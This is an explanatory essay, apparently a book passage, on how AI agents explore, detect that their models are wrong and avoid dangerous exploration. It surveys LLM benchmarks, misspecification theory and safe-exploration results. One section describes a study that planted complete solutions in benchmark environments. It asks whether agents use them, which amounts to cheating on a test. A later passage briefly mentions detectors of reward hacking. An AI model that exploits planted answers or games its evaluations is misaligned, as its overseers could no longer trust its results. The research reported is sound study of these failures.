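The cleaning robot would need three skills to correct its belief about the door: seeking evidence (pushing the door again), noticing a surprise (registering that the door opened) and revising the belief (deleting the note that says the door is locked). A language model can have one of these skills and lack the others. Most studies of these skills used models that developers have since replaced. Their results may not hold for newer models, since scores on one test of exploration rose from under 1% to over 80% during 2026.

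### Seeking evidence

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the classic test of this skill in 1960. Participants were told that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule, and tried to discover the rule by proposing other triples. The experimenter answered yes or no to each. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Someone who suspects that each number must be two more than the last might try 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24, and will hear "yes" both times. Those triples fit both the suspected rule and the real one, so they can't reveal the mistake. The triple 1, 2, 3 would reveal it, because it fits only the real rule.

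*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6 of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right at their first announcement and 21 got it eventually. Those 6 proposed, on average, 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for each one that fit it. Among participants whose first announcement was wrong, the ratio was 0.24.

In April 2026, Jhaveri and colleagues published a version of the task for language models. A model sees a triple and then alternates for 45 turns between guessing the rule and testing a new triple. Each starting triple fits four different rules, any of which may be the hidden one. A model succeeds if any of its guesses is right. The researchers tested eight models, three of them both with and without a long passage of reasoning before each answer, and ran 80 games for each of the resulting eleven setups.

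Success ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached 78% with extra prompting. Every model ran more confirming than disconfirming tests. The ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests ranged from 0.14, where about one test in eight was disconfirming, to 0.72.

The researchers then added prompts that psychologists had developed for people. Think-in-Opposites tells the model to pick a property of the last triple and build a new one with the opposite property. Dual-Goal asks for two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't, so that a triple that gets a "no" is an example of the second rule. The table shows results averaged over models.

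| | No added prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, six models with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Disconfirming tests per confirming test | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Success, five models without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Disconfirming tests per confirming test | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

With reasoning, the two prompts together raised average success from 42% to 56%. Without reasoning, one prompt raised success slightly and the other lowered it.

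Models that ran a larger share of disconfirming tests tended to succeed more often, but the share of such tests can't fully explain success. All three Qwen3 models found more rules when they reasoned at length, even though their ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests fell. For Qwen3-32B, success rose from 33% to 41% while the ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

A confirming test can also refute a guess when the hidden rule is narrower than the guess, as Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 in work that Jhaveri and colleagues cite. Suppose a model starts from 79, 43, 31, which are all prime, and tests 79, 43, 30. If its guess is "all three are prime" and the rule is "at least one is prime", the test contradicts the guess, and a "yes" refutes it. If its guess is "at least one is prime" and the rule is "all three are prime", the same test fits the guess, and a "no" refutes it.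 No disconfirming test could expose the error in this second case, because a triple without any primes fits neither the guess nor the rule and gets the "no" that the model expects. The ratio is a fair measure of good testing only when hidden rules are usually broader than the guesses, as Jhaveri and colleagues say theirs generally are.

Models can also learn the habit through training. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on tests it had proposed under the Think-in-Opposites prompt. They then removed the prompt, gave the model problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and let it retry up to five times after wrong answers. It solved 60% of the problems, compared with 33% before fine-tuning. The larger Qwen3-32B improved from 73% to 80%, a rise small enough to be chance.

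### Committing too early

Agents also have to decide how long to keep testing. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly choose one of two peers to answer arithmetic questions. One peer answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. Before each of the 50 rounds, the model saw how often it had used each peer and how well each had done. They ran the experiment 30 times each with Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5.

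In most runs, the models settled on one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs that peer was the worse one. A bandit algorithm based on optimism kept sampling both peers and usually came to favour the better one.

Fifty rounds are too few to identify the better peer reliably. Even an agent that tried each peer 25 times would see the worse one ahead about one time in five. Some wrong choices are therefore unavoidable, so how early the models stopped comparing peers is better evidence of poor exploration than whether they chose the wrong one. The effect of choosing wrong was also small, a loss of about five correct answers over 50 rounds.

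In larger experiments by Choi and colleagues, prompting models to balance exploration and exploitation often worked less well than choosing peers at random. A separate algorithm that chose the peers for them worked better. Prompts did help in Wason's task, perhaps because Think-in-Opposites gives the model a procedure for building its next test, while a request for balance leaves the model to work out what balance requires.

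An agent can do its job well and still leave much of its environment untested. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (January 2026), Liu, Yuan and colleagues had agents complete tasks in 30 text-based worlds and then quizzed them about those worlds. GPT-5.1 completed 69% of its tasks but answered only 50% of the questions correctly. It scored lowest, at 36%, on questions about properties that an agent can discover only by trying, such as whether a box is locked.

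Comparing models on this quiz is harder. Qwen3-32B completed only 34% of the tasks but scored 59% on the quiz. If an agent hasn't taken the actions needed to learn a fact, the correct reply to a question about that fact is that it can't answer. An agent that explores less faces more such questions, which may have raised Qwen3-32B's score.

Training may be one reason agents test so little. In *Look Before You Leap* (May 2026), Ye, Shi and colleagues placed agents in three text-based worlds for up to 100 steps without a task, and counted how many places, objects and possible actions on a checklist each agent discovered. Agents that had learned by reinforcement learning to complete tasks covered little of the list and kept repeating familiar actions. When the researchers alternated this training with rounds that rewarded coverage of the list, the agents explored more widely and also completed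 more tasks. Someone has to write the checklist, so the method rewards agents for finding what the designers already know is there. It is unclear whether the habit carries over to facts that nobody listed.

### Noticing a planted solution

Seeking evidence achieves little if the agent overlooks what it finds. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) measures this by planting complete solutions in the environments of three existing benchmarks. For Terminal-Bench, which has agents carry out varied tasks on a command line, and SWE-Bench Verified, which has them repair faults in real software, the researchers put a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. For AppWorld, which has agents do everyday jobs such as managing email, they added a command that displays the solution and described that command in the help text.

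The April 2026 study used gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the researchers had fine-tuned. The table gives the range across the three models.

| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened, ran or called it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | At most 6.3% |

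In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b read in 97.5% of runs that a command "returns the complete solution to this task", but it called that command in only 0.5% of them. Its success rate therefore rose only from 40.5% to 43.1%. On Terminal-Bench, where it used the solution more often, its success rate rose from 44.5% to 55.9%.

An agent might also leave the solution alone on purpose because using it looks like cheating. Engländer and colleagues checked whether any of an agent's commands referred to the solution, which doesn't distinguish agents that overlooked it from agents that chose not to use it. But their results suggest that reluctance to cheat is not the main reason agents leave it unused. In every configuration they tried on SWE-Bench Verified, agents that saw the solution were less likely to use it when they also had a dedicated tool for editing files, and reluctance to cheat is unlikely to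 depend on having that tool. They suspect that an agent with an editor starts editing out of habit instead of first examining its surroundings.

When gpt-oss-120b saw the solution on Terminal-Bench, it used that solution 18% of the time at the lowest reasoning-effort setting and 46% at the highest. On AppWorld, more reasoning made almost no difference.

Narrow training seems to make the problem worse. Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned one model on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of command-line tasks, then compared them on AppWorld with planted solutions. With one attempt at each task, the AppWorld-trained model solved 44% of tasks and the broadly trained model solved 35%. With ten attempts, the AppWorld-trained model solved fewer (66%, compared with 69%), and it used the planted solution at least once on 27% of tasks, compared with 42%. It had learned an approach that usually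 works, and had fewer others to try when that approach failed. The researchers also found that narrow training reduced the benefit of extra attempts on the original benchmarks.

### Revising a belief when the rule changes

A planted solution is useful information, but it doesn't contradict anything the agent has learned. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether agents give up a rule that is no longer true.

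The benchmark has 256 episodes set in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. In each episode, the agent handles 96 cases in 12 batches. Each case has eight numbers, and the agent chooses one of four actions, ranging from the weakest intervention to the strongest. A hidden rule based on some of the numbers determines the reward for each action. Before each batch, the agent may probe the rule by making up to 16 cases of its own and seeing the reward every action would receive.

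The rule changes without warning after the fifth, sixth or seventh batch. One of the numbers that mattered stops mattering, another takes its place, and a third has the opposite effect from before. In a cybersecurity episode, for instance, a high reading that used to require a stronger response might now require a weaker one.

The agent keeps the results of its probes and can see its payoffs fall after the change, but by default it loses the details of cases it has already handled. It also knows the four general forms a rule can take, so it could consider the true rule, and the right probes would reveal it. The score is 0 for random choices and 100 for always taking the best action.

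| Model | Score | Different probes per episode | Score for identifying what changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3 | 88 | 63.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 99 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 113 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 42 | 25.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 23 | 10.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6 | 13 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 8 | 13.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 5 | 6.3 |

The weakest models hardly probed at all, but among the best three, those that probed more did worse.

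Wang and colleagues varied the conditions to see what limited the agents' scores. When they left the details of past cases in view, the average score rose by 9.4 points. When they kept the rule fixed, it rose by 6.2 points. When they forced agents to probe before every batch, the average number of probes rose from 33.9 to 53.8, but the score fell by 2.0 points. They conclude that agents can learn from good evidence but choose uninformative probes, though they note that they didn't measure probe quality directly.

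That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it. By the last batch, an agent that keeps its past cases has 88 of them, whereas forced probing added only about 20 probes. The supplied evidence also came from the same kind of cases that the agent had to decide. The figure of 33.9 probes is exactly the average for the six models other than GPT-6 Sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash, so the test of forced probing apparently left out the two strongest models.

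Supplied evidence can also mislead an agent. Qwen3.8-27B did worse when it was given the past cases. It reduced its own probing more than any other model did and seems to have relied on records that the change had made obsolete.

The agents could detect the change simply by repeating an old probe. The same case always has the same payoffs until the rule changes, so a single different answer proves that it has changed. Within most models, the agent identified the change better in episodes where it repeated more probes. But GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one probe per episode on average. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated 16 and still recognised changes less well than Gemini-3.8-Flash, which repeated 10, so agents also differ in how well they interpret a changed answer.

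For the six models that had learned something before the change, the score fell by an average of 27 points in the first batch after it. None had fully recovered by the last two batches, when they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. Wang and colleagues also asked the agents to describe the rule, once before the change and once at the end. The two descriptions were the same in 36% of the episodes the researchers could compare, and in 66% of those for GPT-6 Luna.

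Agents found it harder to reverse a belief than to replace one. In 18% of episodes, they correctly named the number that had stopped mattering and the one that replaced it, but missed the reversal. In only 4%, they caught the reversal but missed the replacement. To recognise a reversal, an agent has to keep paying attention to a number it thinks it already understands.

### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

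Agents nevertheless improved very quickly in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that requires all three skills. It consists of 135 puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026.

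In May, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which examined 160 runs to find out why the two models had failed, with scores of 0.43% and 0.18%. The most common problem was that a model saw what an action did but never turned this into a rule it could plan with. Models also mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions on rules that didn't apply.

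The third problem was that an agent could win with a false theory and then keep believing it. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough to win anyway, and winning made Opus more confident in the theory even though the level hadn't really tested it. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus still thought clicking was the answer, tried to fill each target by clicking on it, and never recovered.

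GPT-5.5 tended to fail in the opposite way. It considered more ideas, sometimes including the right one, but didn't commit to any long enough to make a plan. More doubt might have helped Opus, but it would probably have made GPT-5.5 perform worse.

Six months later, the best models could play these games well.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
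| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The November scores on the standard setup come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reported 79% for Fable 5.2 in November, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the highest score for each model.

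The two setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the standard setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. The model could see its recent moves but not the plans and theories behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Some of the model's apparent inability to learn therefore came from lost memory, since an agent can't compare a prediction with the outcome after the prediction has been deleted.

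Memory doesn't explain the whole rise, since scores on the standard setup also went from under 1% to about 80%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra wrote down each game's rules in a compact notation of its own and planned with them. On the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, so it wasn't winning by trying everything. In another test, where it could write and run programs, Astra built a model of a maze with moving guards and wrote a program that compared the model's predictions with what happened. Astra devised this fit test without being told to look for errors in its theory.

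This progress makes the older studies a poor guide to today's best agents. The studies of Wason's task, delegation and planted solutions tested only models older than GPT-5.5, which could itself barely play these games. AdaExploreBench included models from September 2026, but since then OpenAI has released two newer versions of Sol and Google has released Gemini 4. None of these studies tested Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

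High scores on ARC-AGI-3 also don't establish whether agents look for evidence against their own beliefs, because its games have fixed mechanics and a definite goal. A player with a false theory eventually reaches a level it can't complete, as Opus 4.7 did, and that failure shows that something is wrong. In Wason's task, by contrast, a player with a false rule can keep getting the expected "yes" as long as it keeps testing examples that fit the rule. Likewise, the cleaning robot's false belief about the door never stopped it from crossing the building.

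## How can an agent detect that all its models are wrong?

Bayes' rule only compares an agent's models with one another, so it can never reject them all. If one model gave the latest observation a probability of one in a million and another gave it one in a billion, the odds shift towards the first by a factor of 1,000, just as they would if the probabilities had been 50% and 0.05%. To reject both models, the agent has to use a fit test, which compares each model with the data directly.

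### What a fit test adds

Suppose a model predicts an average reward of 0 for an action, as V did for arm 2, but the true average is 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The average of four trials has a standard error of 1/√4 = 0.5, so it will typically be about four standard errors from the prediction. If the model were right, a gap at least that large would occur about once in 16,000 tests. An agent that raises an alarm at three standard errors will detect this error after four trials 84% of the time. If the model were right, the agent would raise a false alarm about once in 370 tests.

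Smaller errors take longer to find. A gap of d reaches four standard errors after about (4/d)² trials, or 1,600 trials for a gap of 0.1.

The agent has to choose which feature of the data to test. It can't reject a model just for giving the data a low probability, because any particular sequence of 20 coin flips has a probability of about one in a million even if the coin is fair and the model is right. If the robot with the caretaker's door pushes it once an hour for a day, starting just after nine in the morning, it gets twelve successes followed by twelve failures. Its model predicts that half the pushes will succeed, so testing the average reveals no error. Counting how often the result changes between consecutive pushes does reveal one. The result changed only once, while the model predicts 11 or 12 changes and gives at most one change a probability of about 1 in 350,000.

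A fit test can't find errors about actions that the agent never takes. The robot that always takes the long route would pass every test, because none of the tested predictions concern the door. Exploration alone isn't enough either. An agent forced to try the arm that V and G both underrated collected all the evidence it needed, but didn't use it when updating by Bayes' rule. To correct such errors, an agent needs exploration to produce the surprising result and a fit test to detect it.

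### Noise and false alarms

A fit test depends on knowing how noisy the data are. Suppose a model correctly predicts an average reward of 0 but uses a standard deviation of 1 when the true figure is 4. The average of four trials will then be at least four of the model's standard errors from the prediction 32% of the time. Rejecting the model is correct because its noise level is wrong, but the agent may conclude that its predicted average is wrong.

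An agent can also mistake a model's error for noise. Suppose rewards have a true average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, but the model predicts 0. If the agent measures noise by the distance between rewards and predictions, it will find a standard deviation of about 2.2. The average of four trials will then be only 1.8 standard errors from the prediction, and the agent will not detect the error. It can avoid this by measuring noise from how much the four rewards differ from one another.

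Running many tests produces false alarms even when the agent knows the noise level. If it tests 1,000 actions and raises an alarm whenever a result is more than three standard errors from the prediction, about three correct predictions will trigger the alarm by chance.

### Switching when a rival fits better

An agent could also wait for a better model before giving up the one it has, as scientists often do. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies an agent that acts on one model and keeps a rival in reserve. Each model may have unknown parameters, which the agent estimates by Bayes' rule. After every round, the agent calculates the *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of all the data so far under the rival divided by their probability under the original model. The agent switches to the rival if the Bayes factor rises above a threshold α, and switches back if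 it falls below 1/α. Statisticians commonly treat a Bayes factor of 20 as strong evidence.

In Ba's main example, an artist chooses an effort a of 0, 1 or 2. Sales average (a + talent) × demand, and effort costs a(a + 0.5). The true talent is 1 and the true demand is 2, so the best effort is 1, which earns 2.5 on average. The artist is certain of a wrong value for talent and learns only about demand, while the rival model uses the correct value for talent.

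An underconfident artist, who believes talent is 0, will eventually switch to the rival model. At an effort of 1, sales average 4, so the artist infers a demand of 4 and raises effort to 2. Sales then average 6, which implies a demand of only 3, so the artist lowers effort to 1 again. If talent is 0, no single value of demand explains both results. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the rival model has the true demand as well as the true talent, the logarithm of the Bayes factor grows by about 0.2 per round. It passes ln 20, or about 3, after about 15 rounds.

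An overconfident artist, who believes that talent is 2, may never switch to the correct model. Like the agent that overrated its ability, the artist ends up in a situation where the wrong model fits perfectly. The artist makes no effort and infers that demand is 1, so the model predicts sales of (0 + 2) × 1 = 2. True talent is 1 and true demand is 2, so sales do average (0 + 1) × 2 = 2. The correct model makes the same prediction, so the Bayes factor stops growing, and the artist earns 2 per round instead of 2.5.

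Ba proves that this pattern is general. A wrong model can survive against every possible rival, including the truth, if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium in which the agent can settle. Any other wrong model will lose to some rival, however high the threshold. That rival can be only slightly different, since moving all the model's predictions slightly towards the truth makes them fit better. An earlier draft, *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, applies the result to investors. Extreme pessimists can stay pessimistic because they keep out of the stock market, while extreme optimists trade and learn that they are wrong.

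To survive every rival, a model must also assign a prior probability above 1/α to the parameter values that support its equilibrium. For a threshold of α = 20, that means above 5%. To see why, let w be that prior probability. While those values predict the data correctly, the chance that any given rival ever becomes k times as likely as they are is at most 1/k. The agent switches only if the rival becomes at least 20w times as likely, so the chance of a switch is at most 1/(20w), which is below 1 when w is above 5%.

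The condition can favour a simple wrong model over a complex correct one. Suppose the correct model spreads its prior evenly over 100 parameter values, while a wrong rival has one value that happens to predict the results of the agent's current actions perfectly. Both models end up making the same predictions about those results, but the correct model gave the right value a prior of only 1%. The Bayes factor in favour of the wrong model therefore approaches 100, and the agent switches to it. Ba uses this effect to explain how a crude two-sided view of politics can displace a more accurate one.

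Removing the penalty for a spread-out prior causes a different problem. Ba (2025), in the *Online Appendix for “Robust Misspecified Models”*, considers an agent that judges each model by the parameter values that fit best in hindsight. A flexible enough rival will eventually displace even a model that fits perfectly, whatever the threshold for switching. For example, suppose the current model correctly treats a coin as fair, while the rival allows any bias. If the share of heads is z standard errors from one half, the best-fitting bias makes the data about e^(z²/2) times as likely as a fair coin does. This ratio exceeds 20 when z is above 2.45, which has a probability of 1.4% at any given time. But in an endless run of flips, z will eventually exceed any fixed limit. With an ordinary Bayes factor, the chance that the ratio ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%.

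More rivals also mean more false alarms. In the earlier draft, Ba finds that even the true model may fail to survive if the agent can consider any number of rivals at once. For the fair coin, with ten rivals, the chance of wrongly switching is up to 50% at a threshold of 20 and up to 1% at a threshold of 1,000.

Because Ba's agent only compares models with each other, it can't detect when its current model and the rival are equally bad. Ba contrasts this with earlier work by In-Koo Cho and Kenneth Kasa, whose agent checks its model against the data.

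### Becoming more cautious as the fit gets worse

An agent may know that its models fit badly but have no better alternative. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) proposes that the agent keep using its models but trust them less. The agent measures how much better an unrestricted description of the data fits than its best model by taking the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods and dividing by the number of rounds. In the long run, this average misfit approaches the KL divergence of the best model. The agent's level of concern, λ, is the average misfit divided by a constant c.

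The agent then imagines an opponent who can change the probabilities of the outcomes to its disadvantage, but pays a penalty of 1/λ times the KL divergence from the model. If a model predicts payoffs u, the value of an action under that model is

−(1/λ) ln E[e^(−λu)],

where E is the average under the model. The agent averages these values over its posterior and picks the best action. The formula resembles that of the ambiguity-averse bettor, but the bettor used it to penalise disagreement between models. Here it penalises risky outcomes within each model, since the model may have their probabilities wrong.

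Lanzani's simplest example is a bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out, and each bet wins or loses 1. It considers only two probabilities of heads, 90% and 40%. The KL divergence from the true distribution is 0.311 for the 90% model and 0.081 for the 40% model, so a Bayesian agent settles on 40% and bets on tails. It expects to win 0.2 per round but loses 0.2 on average.

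With c = 0.1, the concerned agent reaches λ = 0.81. It then values a bet on tails at −0.19 and does not bet. In this example, the same is true for any c below 0.2. More generally, the agent's behavior depends on how fast its concern grows with misfit.

| Growth of concern | Where behaviour can settle | In the coin bet |
|---|---|---|
| Slower than the average misfit | Berk–Nash equilibrium | Bets on tails and loses 0.2 per round |
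| In proportion to the average misfit | The best action under the best-fitting models, with an allowance for their error | Stays out if c is below 0.2, otherwise bets on tails |
| Faster than the average misfit | The action with the best worst case | Stays out |

An agent whose concern grows too fast overreacts to tiny errors. If one of its models put the probability of heads at 59.9%, the agent could safely bet on heads and win 0.2 per round on average. But that model is still slightly wrong, so with enough flips the agent's concern grows without limit and the agent refuses to bet. Lanzani proves that concern proportional to the average misfit can avoid both mistakes, given a suitable c, which depends on the problem. The agent then earns nearly as much as it could guarantee itself, and does nearly as well as possible when one of its models is nearly right. The proof requires that the same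 model fits best whatever the agent does, which excludes most bandit problems.

Concern can make the agent alternate between betting and staying out. Suppose the agent has settled on a 40% chance of heads, has c = 0.1 and sees the coin only when it bets. If it kept betting, its concern λ would rise to 0.81, but it stops once λ passes 0.405, the level at which betting and staying out are equally good. While it stays out, it sees nothing that its model fails to predict, so the average misfit falls until betting looks attractive again. Because 0.405 is half of 0.81, the agent bets in half of all rounds in the long run, and it loses 0.1 per round on average.

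Lanzani uses the same mechanism to explain cycles in monetary policy. A central bank can choose a cautious policy or an aggressive one, and doesn't realise that the aggressive one also makes inflation more variable. Its model predicts the results of the cautious policy well, so the bank becomes confident in the model and switches to the aggressive policy. The model then fits badly, and the bank returns to the cautious policy.

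This caution doesn't lead the agent to the right answer. To measure the misfit in the coin bet, the agent has to work out that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, but it never bets on heads because it doesn't treat that figure as a possible model. Caution can also make a mistake worse. In another of Lanzani's examples, a buyer bids too low for goods because he doesn't realise that sellers ask more for better ones. Noticing that the model fits badly makes the buyer even less willing to take part.

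Concern for misspecification also does not help an agent whose model fits its own data perfectly. The overconfident artist's misfit is zero in equilibrium, so its concern, λ, falls to zero and the artist acts like an ordinary Bayesian. Another version of *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, also by Lanzani, therefore guarantees only that a correctly specified agent will lose nothing beyond its losses from the usual self-confirming traps.

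### Distrusting models that fit

An agent could instead distrust its models even when they fit. Formenti analyses players who treat every conjecture about their opponents as an approximation, even if it matches all their observations. They judge an action by its worst expected payoff over alternatives to each conjecture, with a penalty on each alternative that usually grows with its distance from the conjecture. They evaluate untried actions using the conjectures they formed while taking their usual action.

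These players care only about the current round, so they never explore to gain information. Distrust can still lead them to try more or fewer actions by changing which action looks best.

Distrust can push a player away from a familiar action. Suppose action H yields 1 if the opponent plays left and 0 if the opponent plays right, while action T always yields 0.5. The opponent always plays left, and the player's conjecture is correct. If the penalty is the squared change in the probability of left, the player values H at 0.75 and chooses it. If the penalty is only 0.4 times as large, the player values H at 0.4 and switches to T, which lowers its actual payoff from 1 to 0.5.

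Distrust of its models can also keep a player from trying anything new. Formenti considers players who observe their own payoffs and worry only about alternatives that would produce the same observations. These players know the average payoff of their usual action, but their conjectures may disagree about other actions. Suppose the usual action pays 0.5, and an untried one pays 0.7 under one conjecture and 0.4 under another. A player who gives the conjectures equal weight expects 0.55 and tries the new action, while one who assumes the worst expects 0.4 and doesn't. Formenti proves that, under these conditions, any equilibrium for players who are less averse to ambiguity is also an equilibrium for players who are more averse to it. This suggests that an agent that distrusts its models needs a separate reason to explore, or it may fall into a certainty trap, where it keeps repeating the action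 whose payoff it knows.

### Corrections that no candidate reward explains

Detectors of reward hacking compare a policy with a trusted one. Similarly, a robot can use people's corrections to detect that its candidate objectives are inadequate. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human–Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a robot estimates both what a person wants and how well its candidate rewards can explain the person's behaviour.

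One method uses the same kind of formula as inverse reward design, but the robot also estimates β, which is near zero when the person's actions look random under every candidate reward. For example, someone might keep pushing a robot arm away from a laptop when the robot's candidate rewards include only the angle of the cup it carries and its height above the table. No candidate explains the pushes, so the estimate of β falls. The robot then changes its objective very little, whereas an ordinary learner might wrongly conclude that the person wants the cup held differently. The method was demonstrated on an arm with seven joints. In an earlier study where people corrected such an arm in person, a related method reduced this kind of unintended learning.

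The method would help the delivery robot whose owner always ordered the longer route because of a sleeping baby. The robot could also consider β = 0, under which the owner picks between the two routes at random. Ten orders in a row for the longer route would then have a probability of 1 in 1,024, compared with 2 in a million under the better of the robot's original candidates. Starting from even odds, the robot would favour β = 0 by about 500 to 1 and stop treating its original candidates as a reason to overrule the owner.

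But a low β can mean either that the robot's rewards leave something out or that the owner is careless. The robot can tell these apart by checking whether carelessness would explain the orders. A careless owner would order the shorter route about half the time, so ten identical orders make carelessness unlikely also. When unexplained corrections follow a consistent pattern, the robot has reason to look for a missing feature.

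In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues let the robot ask a person to teach it the missing feature. When the robot's confidence is low, the person guides its arm from positions where the feature is strong to positions where it is weak, for example from directly above the laptop to well away from it. The robot learns the feature from these movements and adds it to its candidate rewards.

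### What to do after an alarm

A model can fail a fit test and still be good enough to use. With 160,000 trials and noise with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 0.01 is four standard errors. An agent that abandoned every model it could reject would soon have none left. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025) describe misspecification as the norm in the economic models they study, and they find that economists seldom test formally for misspecification in recent applications of one common statistical method.

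The agent should therefore check whether the error could change its choice. If an arm's predicted average is 0 and its true average is 0.5, the agent loses nothing by continuing to prefer an arm whose reward is 1. If the true average is 2, the error matters, and the agent can correct it without a better model by replacing the failed prediction with the average of its own four trials, which will usually be well above 1. Like any separate average, though, this gives no information about actions the agent hasn't tried.

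For those, the agent needs a wider model class. In a review of statistical work on misspecification, the econometrician Timothy Armstrong (2025) notes that much of it expands the wrong model into one that researchers can defend as correct. The robot at the caretaker's door could do the same if it had recorded the time of each push. It could search its records for whatever separates the successes from the failures, and would find that the hour does so perfectly.

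A wide search will also turn up coincidences. If the robot checks 1,000 irrelevant details and accepts any that passes at three standard errors, it will accept about three of them. It should therefore test the new model on pushes it didn't use in the search. If the hour really matters, the door will open at ten the next morning and stay shut at ten that night.

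## When is exploration too dangerous, and what can replace it?

The cleaning robot can safely retry the door because a failed push wastes only a little time. Other actions are *traps*, meaning the agent can't undo their harm. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. In one environment, an agent earns 1 per round as long as it takes action a, but earns 0 forever once it takes action b. In a second environment, the two actions swap roles. Before its first move, the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in, so every rule for choosing that move fails badly in at least one of them.

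### Why an agent that must end up optimal tries everything

Thompson sampling guarantees that the agent eventually does about as well as possible from its current position. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if it has this guarantee in every environment that a computer could simulate. In the strong version, the gap to the best attainable value shrinks to zero, and in the weak version, the gap averaged over time does. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that such an agent can't avoid danger forever.

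Their theorem makes one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, which is that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Then, with probability 1, any given event, such as the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible when the agent no longer keeps returning to any recognisable situation in which it could cause the event with at least a fixed probability.

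Suppose a factory robot often passes a lever. After pulling it nine times without any benefit, the robot never pulls it again.

1. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one, except that the tenth pull brings the maximum reward forever. A computer could simulate this environment, so the guarantee has to hold there too.
2. The robot never makes the tenth pull, so it sees the same things and behaves the same way in both environments.
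3. By the No Heaven assumption, the robot earns less than the maximum in the real environment. It therefore earns less than the maximum in the second one as well, although one pull would have brought the maximum. This contradicts the guarantee.

An asymptotically optimal robot must therefore make the tenth pull. The same argument applies to every later pull and to longer sequences of actions. If each pull has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 459 pulls is below 1%, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. This proof uses an imaginary heaven to keep the agent exploring, whereas the proof about dogmatic priors used an imaginary hell to keep it from trying anything new.

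### Which agents escape the theorem

The No Heaven assumption is mild. It even allows the agent to receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as that reward doesn't fill most of the future the agent cares about. Cohen and colleagues add that the known asymptotically optimal agents, including Thompson sampling, try everything even if the assumption fails.

The requirement that the agent succeed in every computable environment matters more. If the robot's designers could rule out a reward on the tenth pull, the robot could stop pulling. But designers who rule out some environments may exclude the true one by mistake.

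The word "incapacitated" in the paper's title is an interpretation, because the agent's destruction also becomes inaccessible if somebody removes the lever. Cohen and colleagues accept that a chess program isn't incapacitated just because it can't destroy itself, but argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its freedom before it could no longer do so. The theorem sets no time limit, so the dangerous attempts could be very rare.

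The theorem doesn't apply to agents that aim for less than asymptotic optimality. A Bayes-optimal agent isn't asymptotically optimal, because it may give up on the better option, as it did in the choice between A and B. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for such an agent to stop exploring, given the dangers of trying everything.

### Letting a mentor explore

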